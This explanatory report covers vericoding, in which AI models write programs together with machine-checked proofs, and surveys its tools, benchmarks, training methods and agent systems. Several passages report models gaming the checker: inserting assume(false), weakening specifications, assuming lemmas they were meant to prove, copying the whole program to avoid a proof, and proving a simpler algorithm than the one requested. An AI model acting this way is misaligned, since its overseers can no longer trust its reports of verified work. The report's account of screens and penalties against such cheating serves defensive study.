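# Vericoding: what AI tools can prove about programs, and whether they can do it for learned policies

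## What vericoding is, and the terms it rests on

Vericoding means using an AI model to write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The specification states what the program must do, in a logical language with exact rules. A separate piece of software, the proof checker, checks the proof mechanically and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts the proof, the program meets its specification on every permitted input, including inputs that nobody tested.

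Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, from the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the word "vericoding" in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025). They meant it as a contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes code that may have bugs. In vericoding, the request is a formal specification that defines exactly what the code must do to be correct.

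Vericoding also differs from verifying existing code, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing. A vericoding model has to write both. That is more work, but if the model can't complete a proof, it can rewrite the program to make it easier to verify. Theorem proving in mathematics uses the same proof languages and many of the same techniques, but it only has to produce a proof of a statement, not a program that runs.

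The meaning of "vericoding" is not settled. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, use it for a longer task in which the model starts from a natural-language description and writes the specification as well as the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also includes getting the specification right in the model's task. The narrower sense, in which the specification is given, is more useful because it separates errors in the program from errors in the specification. A proof shows that the program meets its specification, but the specification can still fail to capture what anyone wanted.

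People have long wanted to prove programs correct, but until recently, for most software, a proof cost more than living with the bugs. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C.

AI has changed that calculation because models can now write long proofs and also write a lot of the code that would need proving. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of a compiler in about four days. The researcher guiding it had needed several months to write a comparable proof by hand. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, puts the share of new code written by AI at 25–30% at Google and Microsoft.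 He also quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy on what happens to human review: "I don't read the diffs [lists of changed lines] anymore."

De Moura created Lean, one of the main tools for this work, so he is hardly neutral. But review and testing often missed subtle bugs well before AI wrote any code. Heartbleed, a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of code review, and Bursuc and colleagues mention a flaw in the Bash command shell that lasted 25 years. Testing tries a program on only some inputs, because there are nearly always too many to try them all.

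### A worked example: the largest element of an array

A program that finds the largest number in an array is small enough to show every part of the method. In Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in, it looks like this:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
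{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The top line names the method, its input (an array `a` of integers) and its output `m`. The three lines under it are the method's contract.

The word `requires` marks a precondition, which must be true before the method runs. Here the array must not be empty, because an empty array has no largest element and the program's first step, reading `a[0]`, would fail. A course handout from the University of Maryland shows Dafny rejecting a similar program, which finds the smallest element, until its author adds this line.

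The word `ensures` marks a postcondition, which must be true when the method returns. This contract requires that no element is larger than `m` and that some element equals `m`. A teaching example from the University of Utah includes only the first requirement, which a method that returned the largest element plus one would also satisfy. Together, the two requirements allow only one answer. An example file in Debian's Dafny package, *maximum.dfy*, states this as a short lemma for a sequence of numbers, and Dafny proves it without help.

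The top line and the contract are the specification. In a vericoding task, a person writes those four lines and the model writes everything between the outer braces.

Most of what the model writes here is ordinary code. The loop walks along the array and updates `m` whenever it meets something larger. On the array [4, 9, 2], `m` starts at 4, becomes 9 and stays there. The `invariant` lines have no effect when the program runs, but the proof needs them. A loop can repeat any number of times, and a verifier cannot follow every possible run, so it needs an invariant, which is a statement that is true when the loop starts and still true after every pass. In this program the invariant amounts to "`m` is the largest of the first `i` elements".

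Write Inv(i, m) for the three invariant lines taken together, and n for the length of the array. The verifier then makes three checks.

The invariant must hold at the start, when i is 1 and m is a[0]. Inv(1, a[0]) is true because the array is not empty and a[0], the only element seen so far, is the largest.

Each pass through the loop must preserve the invariant. Suppose Inv(i, m) holds and i < n, so the loop runs again. If a[i] > m, the new value of m is a[i], which is larger than every earlier element, so Inv(i+1, a[i]) holds. If a[i] ≤ m, m does not change. It is still one of the elements seen and at least as large as all of them, so Inv(i+1, m) holds.

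When the loop ends, the invariant must imply the postconditions. The loop stops only when i ≥ n, and the invariant includes i ≤ n, so i equals n. "The first i elements" are then the whole array, and the other two invariant lines become the two postconditions.

This is a proof by induction, and it covers arrays of any length. The last check fails without the bound i ≤ n, because after a loop the verifier can use only the invariant and the fact that the loop condition has become false, as the Dafny guide explains for a similar loop. Dafny also proves that the program never reads outside the array and that the loop ends, since n − i shrinks on every pass and cannot drop below zero.

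Bursuc and colleagues found that models had little trouble writing implementations but struggled with the proofs. In Dafny, writing a proof means finding invariants and other intermediate assertions.

### Two families of tool

To carry out those checks, Dafny converts the code, the specification and the annotations into one big formula and uses a solver to check whether that formula is always true, according to the course notes *Lecture 25*. The solver is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that automatically determines whether logical and arithmetic formulas can be satisfied, meaning whether any values of the variables make them true. To show that a formula is always true, the verifier gives the solver its negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the original formula is always true. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both use a solver called Z3.

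An SMT solver can prove simple facts about whole numbers or true-or-false values automatically, but it usually cannot do induction by itself, as the Verus guide warns. Somebody therefore has to write the invariant, which breaks the induction into steps that don't require induction. The automation can also be unstable. Dafny's documentation mentions programs that verify and then fail or time out after a small edit or an update to Dafny itself.

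Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, languages in which the author writes out the proof step by step. A typical step is a command called a tactic, such as "split into cases" or "use induction on i". Each tactic produces a piece of a fully explicit proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks the result. According to the Lean manual, the kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Proof assistants can express arguments far beyond what an SMT solver can handle. They also require much more writing, and in the 2025 tests by Bursuc and colleagues, models did far worse in Lean than in Dafny.

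An example from Feng and colleagues gives an idea of what automation can prove and what needs a written proof. They use Velvet, a verifier that combines both approaches inside Lean, to check a program that decides whether a number is not prime. Velvet turns the program's correctness into 15 obligations, or separate statements to prove. Automation, including an SMT solver, proved 14 of them. The remaining one needed a written proof because it is a small theorem of number theory, which states that checking for divisors up to a number's square root is enough to tell whether it is prime.

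### Why the author of a proof can be untrusted

Language models make things up, but this does little harm in a proof. In the array program, the model only suggests the invariants, and the verifier checks each one. A false invariant fails at the start or on some pass of the loop. A true but useless one, such as "i is at least 1", passes those checks but doesn't imply the postconditions. In both cases the verifier rejects the program and the model can try again. For this reason, Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models.

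The arrangement is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025), one of the researchers behind the original vericoding benchmark, compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. He says 300 lines of Python are enough for a proof checker.

That argument is strongest for proof assistants. A Lean proof is an explicit object that other people's kernels can recheck, and de Moura wants independent kernels in different languages for this purpose. A Dafny user has to trust a large solver and the software that translates programs into formulas for it.

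Kernels are not infallible either. Lean (2026) release notes from July describe a bug, since fixed, that allowed malicious code to get any false theorem accepted. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to cheat. For high-risk cases, it recommends checking proofs with several independently written kernels and comparing the statement the AI proved with a trusted copy of the one it had to prove. No checker can determine whether that statement was the right one to prove.

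### Policies and learned policies

The array program follows rules that a person or a model wrote down, but many of the systems people want guarantees for have no such rules.

A policy is a function from what a system observes to the action it takes. For example, a car that has to keep clear of the vehicle in front might observe the gap d, in metres, and the speed v at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. It then either brakes or does not. A programmer could write this policy as the rule "brake if d < 3v", which makes the car brake if a collision is less than three seconds away.

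A learned policy is one whose behaviour depends on trained numerical weights instead of written rules. For the same car, it might compute 1.7v − 0.6d + 0.2 and brake whenever the result is positive. A training procedure adjusted these weights gradually until the car did well in practice runs. With three weights, a person can still work out that the policy brakes when d is below roughly 2.8v + 0.3, which is close to the programmer's rule. Neural networks used as policies can have thousands or billions of weights, with non-linear steps in between, and a reader usually can't point to any line in them as the reason for braking.

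Tegmark proposes that people stop deploying the most powerful networks directly and instead use AI to rewrite what the networks have learned as ordinary code with a proof. He argues that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than have him fly the rocket himself. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted this way, but he offers no test of this in the talk. The success rates he cites come from tasks in which the specification was already given, which is a different problem from extracting an unknown rule from a network.

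Can AI tools that write a program and prove it correct also prove properties of learned policies? When a proof about the network itself isn't feasible, how well can a proof about the system it controls, or about code that surrounds or replaces the network, substitute for one?

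## How a vericoding tool finds a proof

Most vericoding tools find proofs by trial and error. A model proposes a program and a proof. If the checker rejects them, it lists the errors and the model tries again. In their 2025 tests, Bursuc and colleagues ran a very simple version of this loop on commercial models with no special training. Most later systems add something to this loop.

### The basic loop

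The loop starts from a task file that contains a specification and some holes. A Dafny file has one hole for the body of the program and another for helper functions and lemmas, which are small theorems that the main proof can use. In a Lean file, the word `sorry` stands in for each missing program or proof. The steps are:

1. A script puts the file into a prompt, and the model returns one block of text for each hole.
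2. The script inserts the blocks into the original task file. The model only fills holes, so it cannot weaken the specification.
3. A screen searches the blocks for constructs that bypass the checker. Dafny's `assume`, for example, makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. Any program that starts with `assume false` will verify, because anything follows from a false statement.
4. The checker runs on the whole file.
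5. If the file passes both the screen and the checker, the task counts as solved. Otherwise the script builds a new prompt from the original file, the failed attempt and the error messages, and the model tries again.

Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts per task, or ten for a difficult set of tasks about arithmetic on large numbers. In the repair prompt, they told the model to fix syntax and type errors before proof errors. In Lean, the model may leave a `sorry` in an early attempt to get feedback on the rest of the proof, but the final version must not contain any. The screen also covers a trick that the researchers thought of themselves and no model tried, in which a model would open a comment in one block and close it in another to erase the specification in between.

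Each attempt builds on the previous one, and the researchers suggest that a model could therefore get stuck on a bad approach. They did not test restarting from scratch.

### Adding two binary strings

One of the large-number tasks asks for a program that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a sequence of 0s and 1s with the ones digit first. The specification defines the value of a sequence, written V here, by taking one bit at a time off the front:

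```
V([])      = 0
V([x] + t) = x + 2·V(t)
```

So [0, 1, 1] has the value 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The precondition is that both inputs contain only 0s and 1s. The postconditions are that the output also contains only 0s and 1s, and that its value is the sum of the two input values. The specification doesn't include a method for adding. In the Dafny version, V is a "ghost" function, which proofs can use but the running program cannot call.

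A natural program adds the way people do on paper. It starts at the ones digit with a carry c of 0. At each position it adds the two input bits and the carry, divides the sum by 2, writes down the remainder, and keeps the quotient as the new carry. At the end it writes down the last carry. To add 3 and 6, or [1, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1], it writes 1, 0, 0 and then a final carry of 1. The result, [1, 0, 0, 1], has the value 9.

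The loop needs an invariant. If the inputs have equal length and r is the output after i positions, this one works:

```
V(r) + 2^i · c = V(first i bits of v1) + V(first i bits of v2)
```

It means that the output so far, plus the carry at its place value, equals the sum of the input bits read so far. The verifier has to show that each pass through the loop preserves this equation, and here it is likely to get stuck. The program adds new bits at the end of r, while the definition of V takes bits off the front, and nothing in the file connects the two. The missing connection is a lemma about adding a bit b to the end of a sequence s of length n:

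```
V(s + [b]) = V(s) + 2^n · b
```

The proof is by induction on the length of s. If s is empty, both sides equal b. Otherwise s has the form [x] + t, and

```
V([x] + t + [b]) = x + 2·V(t + [b])
                 = x + 2·(V(t) + 2^(n-1) · b)
                 = V(s) + 2^n · b
```

where the second line uses the lemma for the shorter sequence t. Once the verifier can apply this lemma to the output and to both inputs, the rest is algebra.

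Without the lemma, Dafny reports the line number of the loop invariant it could not prove is maintained. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) shows a similar report from Verus, which flags an invariant that fails at the end of a loop body and an addition that might overflow. Such a message shows the model where the proof failed, but often not why. The program might handle the carry wrongly, or the program and the invariant might both be right and only the lemma missing.

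The overflow message is easier to act on. In the Verus version of the task, the bits are 8-bit integers. Two bits and a carry add up to at most 3, which fits, but the verifier can confirm this only if the invariant states that the carry is 0 or 1.

A model that can't find the lemma can also rewrite the program so that the proof needs no separate lemma and no powers of two. For example, a recursive version can take the first bit off each input, output one bit, and call itself on the remaining bits with the new carry. This program works through the sequence from the front, just as V does. If the two first bits and the carry add up to m, the output starts with the remainder of m divided by 2, and the quotient passes to the next call as the carry. The value of the output is then m plus twice the sum of the remaining inputs' values, which is the required sum.

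For this reason, Bursuc and colleagues let models rewrite their programs between attempts. But a program that is easy to prove may run badly. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a repair loop for Dafny and tested it on programming-competition problems. It verified 127 programs for the easy and medium problems, but only 38 of them passed the competition's own tests. The other 89 failed because they ran out of time or memory, not because of wrong answers. The specifications set no limits on speed, so a slow program that was easy to prove counted as a success. Translating Dafny into Python also caused some of the slowness.

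A system can discourage this in its instructions. *Maestro* (2026), a group of cooperating agents for Lean, instructs its coding agent to put correctness first, efficiency second and ease of proof third.

### Why the proof is harder than the program

No single model in the 2025 tests solved more than about a quarter of the large-number tasks in Dafny, even with ten attempts. The addition program is a standard exercise. The invariant is harder because the model has to come up with the term 2^i · c, which appears in neither the program nor the specification.

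A Lean solution by GPT-5, which Bursuc and colleagues print in full, required the same kind of invention. The task was to compute a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. GPT-5's program keeps track of four consecutive numbers, and its helper lemma states that all four are correct at every step. A lemma about one number would have been too weak for the induction, because the next number depends on all four.

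Another difficulty, according to *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), is that when an SMT solver fails, it gives little guidance on how to fix an invariant. In Lean, a failed proof shows the exact statement left to prove and the facts available for proving it. If those facts are too weak, the invariant needs strengthening.

Models have also trained on much less proof code than ordinary code. When Breen and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2026, they found about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files.

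Ma, Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). They trained a specialist model to write proofs for finished programs, then had it redo the proofs in another model's submissions without changing the code. In 165 of 1,589 attempts (about 10%), the original submission failed but the same program passed with the specialist's proof, so the coding model had written a correct program and lacked only a valid proof.

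### Training on the checker's feedback

The checker can also help improve the model, because it can pick out correct proofs without a human grader. This helps most when there are few examples to learn from, as with Verus, which had fewer than ten public code repositories when Aggarwal and colleagues built AlphaVerus in 2024.

AlphaVerus has the model translate Dafny programs into Verus, keeps the translations that verify, and puts them into later prompts as examples, without changing the model's weights. If a translation fails, the system tries several repairs, scores each by how many functions verify and how many errors remain, and continues from the more promising ones. With the collected examples and this search, Llama 3.1 70B solved 32.9% of the tasks in a set of 85 small Verus functions, up from 11.8%. Both figures count a task as solved if any of 256 tries succeeded.

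The system also needed a filter against cheating. When the researchers removed it, the model produced a program containing `assume(false)`. The program verified and became an example for later prompts, and the model soon used the same trick everywhere.

In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) used verified programs to train the model itself. Their system took programming-contest problems with known Python solutions, wrote Dafny specifications for them, and generated programs and proofs until the verifier accepted them. This produced about 2,700 verified programs. The researchers split the records of these runs into 19,000 smaller training exercises, such as writing code for a given specification or repairing a failed proof. After training, a small model with 7 billion weights could fill in the missing proofs for 56.9% of the programs in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written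 Dafny programs, up from 32.4% before.

Reinforcement learning uses the checker during training. The model makes several attempts at each task, a formula scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Re:Form* (2025) used Dafny's verdict as the score. With a pass-or-fail score, every attempt at a hard task may score zero, and the model then learns nothing from them.

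Ma and colleagues give partial credit. Before the model starts, their system counts how many statements of each kind the verifier will have to prove: N postconditions, for example, or N checks that the program stays inside an array. If e of the N fail, that kind scores r = (N − e)/N, or zero if e is larger than N. The partial score is a weighted average:

```
Ω = Σ w·r / Σ w
```

When the model writes the whole program, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks have weight 0.5. If a task has two of each, an attempt that proves everything except one postcondition scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67, instead of the zero it would get under pass-or-fail scoring. The system fixes the number of postconditions and safety checks in advance so that the model can't raise its score by adding statements that are trivial to prove.

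A complete proof earns 2 extra points. An attempt that changes the specification loses a point and gets no bonus, so it scores below any honest attempt. An attempt that assumes what it should prove loses 3 points, so it scores lower than submitting nothing.

After training with this score, a model with 35 billion weights solved 93.5% of DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%, writing both the program and the proof. With a pass-or-fail score and the same training otherwise, the model reached 71.0%. The researchers report whichever saved version of each model did best on the test tasks, so the absolute figures are probably somewhat high, but they did this for both scoring methods. The model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on another set of tasks in Verus, which was not part of its training.

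Training the same model to imitate finished proofs lowered its score to 53.2%. ATLAS, which seems to conflict with this result, started from a much weaker model and included repairs in its training examples. Ma and colleagues think finished proofs alone don't teach a model what to try when its current proof is failing.

The trained model came close to Claude Opus 4.7 when it could write its own program (93.5% against 97.6%), but was well behind when it had to prove a program somebody else had written (76.7% against 95.4%). Ma and colleagues conclude that the remaining weakness is in writing proofs. The gap may also be partly because a model given a fixed program cannot switch to one that is easier to prove.

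### Dividing the work among agents

An agent is a model that can run tools and decide on its next step. Many vericoding systems now use several agents, each with its own job. In AxDafny, one agent proposes a solution, another looks for cheating that the automatic screen missed, and a separate model call records lessons from earlier attempts. With up to 20 attempts per problem, the system solved 56.4% of the competition problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Much of that difference may come from the extra attempts. On DafnyBench, where the programs already exist, most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. Problems that required a whole new program kept benefiting from further rounds.

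WybeCoder, the system by Gloeckle and colleagues, divides the proof itself. It is built on Velvet, the verifier inside Lean that Feng and colleagues used for their prime-number example. An SMT solver first proves what it can. The system then gives each remaining statement to a separate agent as its own theorem. If an agent decides its theorem is impossible to prove, it can ask for a change to the program or its invariants. Every invariant has a name, so the system can match old proofs to the new version and keep the ones that still work.

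Dividing the proof produced mixed results. On 189 Lean tasks from a benchmark called Verina, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 55.6% to 57.7% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 74.1% to 66.7%, even though the divided version was nominally allowed twice as many model turns. A strong model may do better when it works on the whole problem at once. Gloeckle and colleagues still think the method is promising for longer proofs, such as one for the sorting algorithm heapsort, where the system kept making progress over hundreds of model calls, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

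Separating the coder from the prover has a clearer benefit. When Ma and colleagues added their proof specialist to the training loop, the success rate on DafnyBench rose from 88.7% to 93.5%.

Aristotle, a prover from the AI company Harmonic, does only the proving. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that it proved 160 of Verina's 189 statements about existing programs and disproved 23 others, settling 96.8% of them. In one disproof, Aristotle found a five-number list on which a program that picks the most frequent numbers in a list violates its specification. Gloeckle and colleagues point out that many Verina specifications already contain a function that computes the answer, so it is unclear how much the 96.8% figure shows about writing new code.

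### Looking up lemmas

Retrieval systems search a library for relevant lemmas or proof hints and add them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to invent a lemma that somebody has already proved. Breen and colleagues cite DafnyPro, an earlier tool that solved 86.2% of DafnyBench with a hand-picked library of hints and 76.2% without it. Their own system reached 92.7% with no such library, but it used a newer model, so hints may matter less as models improve.

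In Lean, the agent can search for the proof itself. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave general coding agents live feedback from Lean, written advice on tactics, and a search tool for Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. The best agent completed 59 of 161 tasks from start to finish, including writing the specification, compared with a best result of one task in the benchmark's original evaluation. The agents also used newer models, so the search tool can account for only part of that gain.

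### Long runs in Lean and Rocq

The largest projects run for days or weeks and involve thousands of proofs. An agent works through a plan, checks each step with the proof assistant, and revises earlier definitions when a proof fails. June 2026 slides from the developers of Lean describe how Ilya Sergey, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for smart contracts. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

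Some long jobs need less supervision because a program can generate the specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, models translated a textbook's worth of Rocq into Lean, with a proof that each translation was faithful. A tool derived the correctness statement from the original Rocq code. The models completed 97% of the 1,276 statements on their own.

People who have used these agents on their own projects are less enthusiastic. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 article from the verification company Galois, describes how one of its engineers used Claude Code to translate an old research paper into Lean. The agent completed many difficult steps and wrote about 2,500 lines, roughly half of the planned work, but the engineer thought it had probably been slower than working by hand. The worst errors were rare misunderstandings that Lean did not detect. The agent wrote its mistaken idea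 into the comments, later treated those comments as correct, and wrote more code based on them.

A year later, Spiwack (2026) reported better results in *Are we formal proofs yet?* but was not convinced either. Spiwack, a proof expert at the software company Tweag, wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and had an agent write the code and proofs in Rocq. This was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but no faster than writing only the program. He was impressed that the agent added a missing lemma in another file without being asked, and that it could repair old proofs after the code changed.

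Most of the extra time went into work on the specification, which the benchmarks supply. The solver's main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack got it wrong at first, so the agent spent a long time trying to prove something unprovable. He estimates that generating the proofs cost about 100 times as much as generating the code, and he often used up a week's allowance of model use in less than two days.

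He also had to watch for cheating, since his agent could edit every file. It changed specifications, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. These changes were hard to spot among thousands of lines of new proof. Spiwack recommends keeping the important theorems in a separate place, where any change to them is easy to see.

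## Which programs the benchmarks cover, and how many are solved

AI systems now solve almost every task in several of the main benchmarks for verified code. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) describes a proving service that wrote both a program and a proof for all 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms. In February, no model in AlgoVeri's own tests had got more than about 26% of those tasks past Lean's checker. The service also proved 188 of Verina's 189 tasks and showed that the remaining one was false as stated. Its model has freely available weights and no special training for these tasks. At list prices, an AlgoVeri task cost about nine cents.

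These scores apply to a narrow class of programs. Success rates are lower outside that class, and there is hardly any data on some kinds of program.

### What the tasks have in common

Most benchmark tasks share these limits:

- The model writes one function. A minority of tasks ask for several small functions that work together.
- The program is short. Bursuc and colleagues put the typical solution in their benchmark at under 100 lines. In *Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the median reference program has 9 lines and the longest has 38.
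- The program is sequential, which means that it does one thing at a time and nothing else changes its data while it runs.
- The data are discrete, such as whole numbers, true-or-false values, text, and lists or trees of these.
- All the input is there when the function starts. The function does not have to read a sensor or wait for a message.
- The specification already exists, and the model only has to satisfy it.

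The program that finds the largest element of an array meets all six conditions.

Concurrent programs are mostly missing from the benchmarks. In a concurrent program, several processes run at once, and their steps can interleave in many orders. Suppose two processes each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition disappears. A proof has to rule this out for every possible order of steps. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made of whole code repositories, leaves out concurrent protocols because their existing formal versions don't fit into a Lean project of moderate size. A newer benchmark, *VerusWeave* (2026), covers proof repair in concurrent Verus programs.

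Programs that calculate with fractions are rare too. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so most operations round their result. In the standard 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A proof about such a program must account for the rounding and can't rely on ordinary algebra. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated about a thousand Rust programs into Lean with tools that had no model of floating-point arithmetic. The researchers replaced floating-point square roots with a whole-number version.

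Few benchmarks include large codebases, and hardly any include programs that respond to the physical world. A learned policy that drives a car uses floating-point arithmetic and takes its input from sensors, so it is unlike the programs the benchmarks usually cover, regardless of its weights.

### The 2025 baseline

The benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025 has 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some came from earlier verification benchmarks, including DafnyBench, Verina and CLEVER. Others were adapted from programming exercises or from the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical arrays in Python. After quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained for the experiments.

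The researchers tested nine models, usually with five attempts per task:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The last column can reflect 45 attempts at a task, so the middle column better shows what someone could have got from one tool at the time. The Lean row also leaves out 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS, which have weaker specifications. Of those, 41.8% were solved by at least one model. Some FVAPPS tasks require several functions. One requires the insert and remove operations of a heap, a structure that always returns its smallest or largest element, plus a proof that removing the elements one by one produces a sorted list.

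Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between languages. Dafny uses mathematical integers, which can be any size. Verus uses mathematical integers in specifications but Rust's fixed-size integers in running code, so the model has to convert between them and prove that nothing overflows. Verus is also newer, and models have trained on less of it. For Lean, they think the main problem was that models had trained mostly on mathematical proofs and much less on proofs about code. A person writing Lean also sees the state of the proof continuously, while the models in this test received it only five times per task.

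In Dafny, 77.9% of the NumPy tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 55.8% in Verus and 7.6% in Lean. The Lean versions used a recently added feature for writing preconditions and postconditions, and the researchers attribute the low Lean score to the feature being new.

The tasks also differed between languages, because language models translated specifications from one language to another, and some translations failed while others changed the specification's meaning. A difference in scores between two languages could therefore come from the languages or from the tasks.

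Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification was a poor predictor of success. The researchers compare this to Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but has a very long proof. Hard tasks often need more code, so length itself may not be what causes failure.

Models have improved a lot since then, and DafnyBench has the longest record of their progress. The best score for filling in its missing proofs rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 tests, and Ma and colleagues later measured 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* cautions that DafnyBench tests local repairs, not specification repair or proofs that depend on a whole repository.

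### The same algorithms in three languages

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *AlgoVeri* to compare the languages fairly. They argue that in earlier collections, success might mean proving only that a program stays within its array's bounds in one language, but proving the whole result correct in another. For each of 77 textbook algorithms, experts wrote the same contract in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

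The algorithms are also harder than most earlier tasks because many depend on a global property. In a red-black tree, for example, which is a search tree whose nodes are either red or black, every path from the root to a leaf must contain the same number of black nodes. It is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement of a few nodes keeps the elements in order, but much harder to prove that a full insertion keeps these counts equal, because the argument has to cover the whole tree.

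In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of programs that the checker accepted. The second is the share that also passed a language model's review of whether the program used the requested algorithm.

| Model and repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |

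The review matters because a contract usually states what the result must be, not how to compute it. Bubble sort and merge sort satisfy the same contract, although merge sort is much faster on long lists. Some models in this test proved a simpler version of the algorithm they were asked for, and some tried to bypass the checker. Slow programs can also pass the checker, as they did in the competition problems that Breen and colleagues used.

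Dafny still led when the contracts were identical, so mismatched tasks can't explain all of its lead. Which of Verus and Lean did better depended on the model. Zhao and colleagues also examined Gemini's errors. In Dafny, Gemini fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the logic. In Verus, these errors kept recurring through all 15 rounds, perhaps because the code has to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean, Gemini often cited lemmas that did not exist.

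Eureka has since solved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, up from about a quarter nine months earlier. It solved 85.7% in its first run and the rest after restarting from saved work. Its agents can search Lean's library and test up to 32 candidate steps at once before they change the file. Eureka's final check confirms that the specification is unchanged and the proof is valid, but not that the program uses the requested algorithm, so its 100% is comparable to the first figure in each cell above, not the second. Even so, the improvement means that Lean's earlier low scores were due more to the models and tools of early 2026 than to Lean itself.

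### Proofs for competition problems

Results on Rust programs have jumped similarly. *VeriContest* (2026) contains about a thousand problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, with specifications for Verus. In May, the strongest model, GPT-5.5, could prove only 13.8% of the finished programs correct with one attempt at each.

By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had translated all the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, although the agents could run Lean any number of times before submitting.

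One of the problems asks for a function that reverses the digits of a number, so that 123 becomes 321. The specification defines the answer with a helper function, which takes the digits still to process and the result so far:

```
rev(0, a) = a
rev(x, a) = rev(x div 10, 10·a + x mod 10)
```

The full version also handles negative numbers and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit into 32 bits. The program uses a loop with two variables, `cur` for the remaining digits and `res` for the result so far. For the input 123, they take the values (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321).

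The central part of the invariant that Claude found is

```
rev(cur, res) = R
```

where R is the correct answer. It holds at the start, because the specification defines R as rev(x, 0). Each pass through the loop does exactly what the second line of the definition does, so the value of rev(cur, res) doesn't change. When `cur` reaches 0, the first line gives rev(0, res) = res, so `res` equals R.

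This proof is short because it only has to show that the loop follows the method the specification gives for computing the answer. The binary addition task was harder in this respect because its specification gave no method.

The jump from 13.8% to 100% combines a better model, more attempts and a different proof language. To separate these effects, Serbanuta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write ordinary Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 (36%) at the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Since these problems are probably harder than average, the newer model was clearly better even without retries, but most of its successes needed the checker's feedback. The model may also have seen the Verus reference proofs, which had been public since May. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before, so the main result can't be explained by the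 model recalling them.

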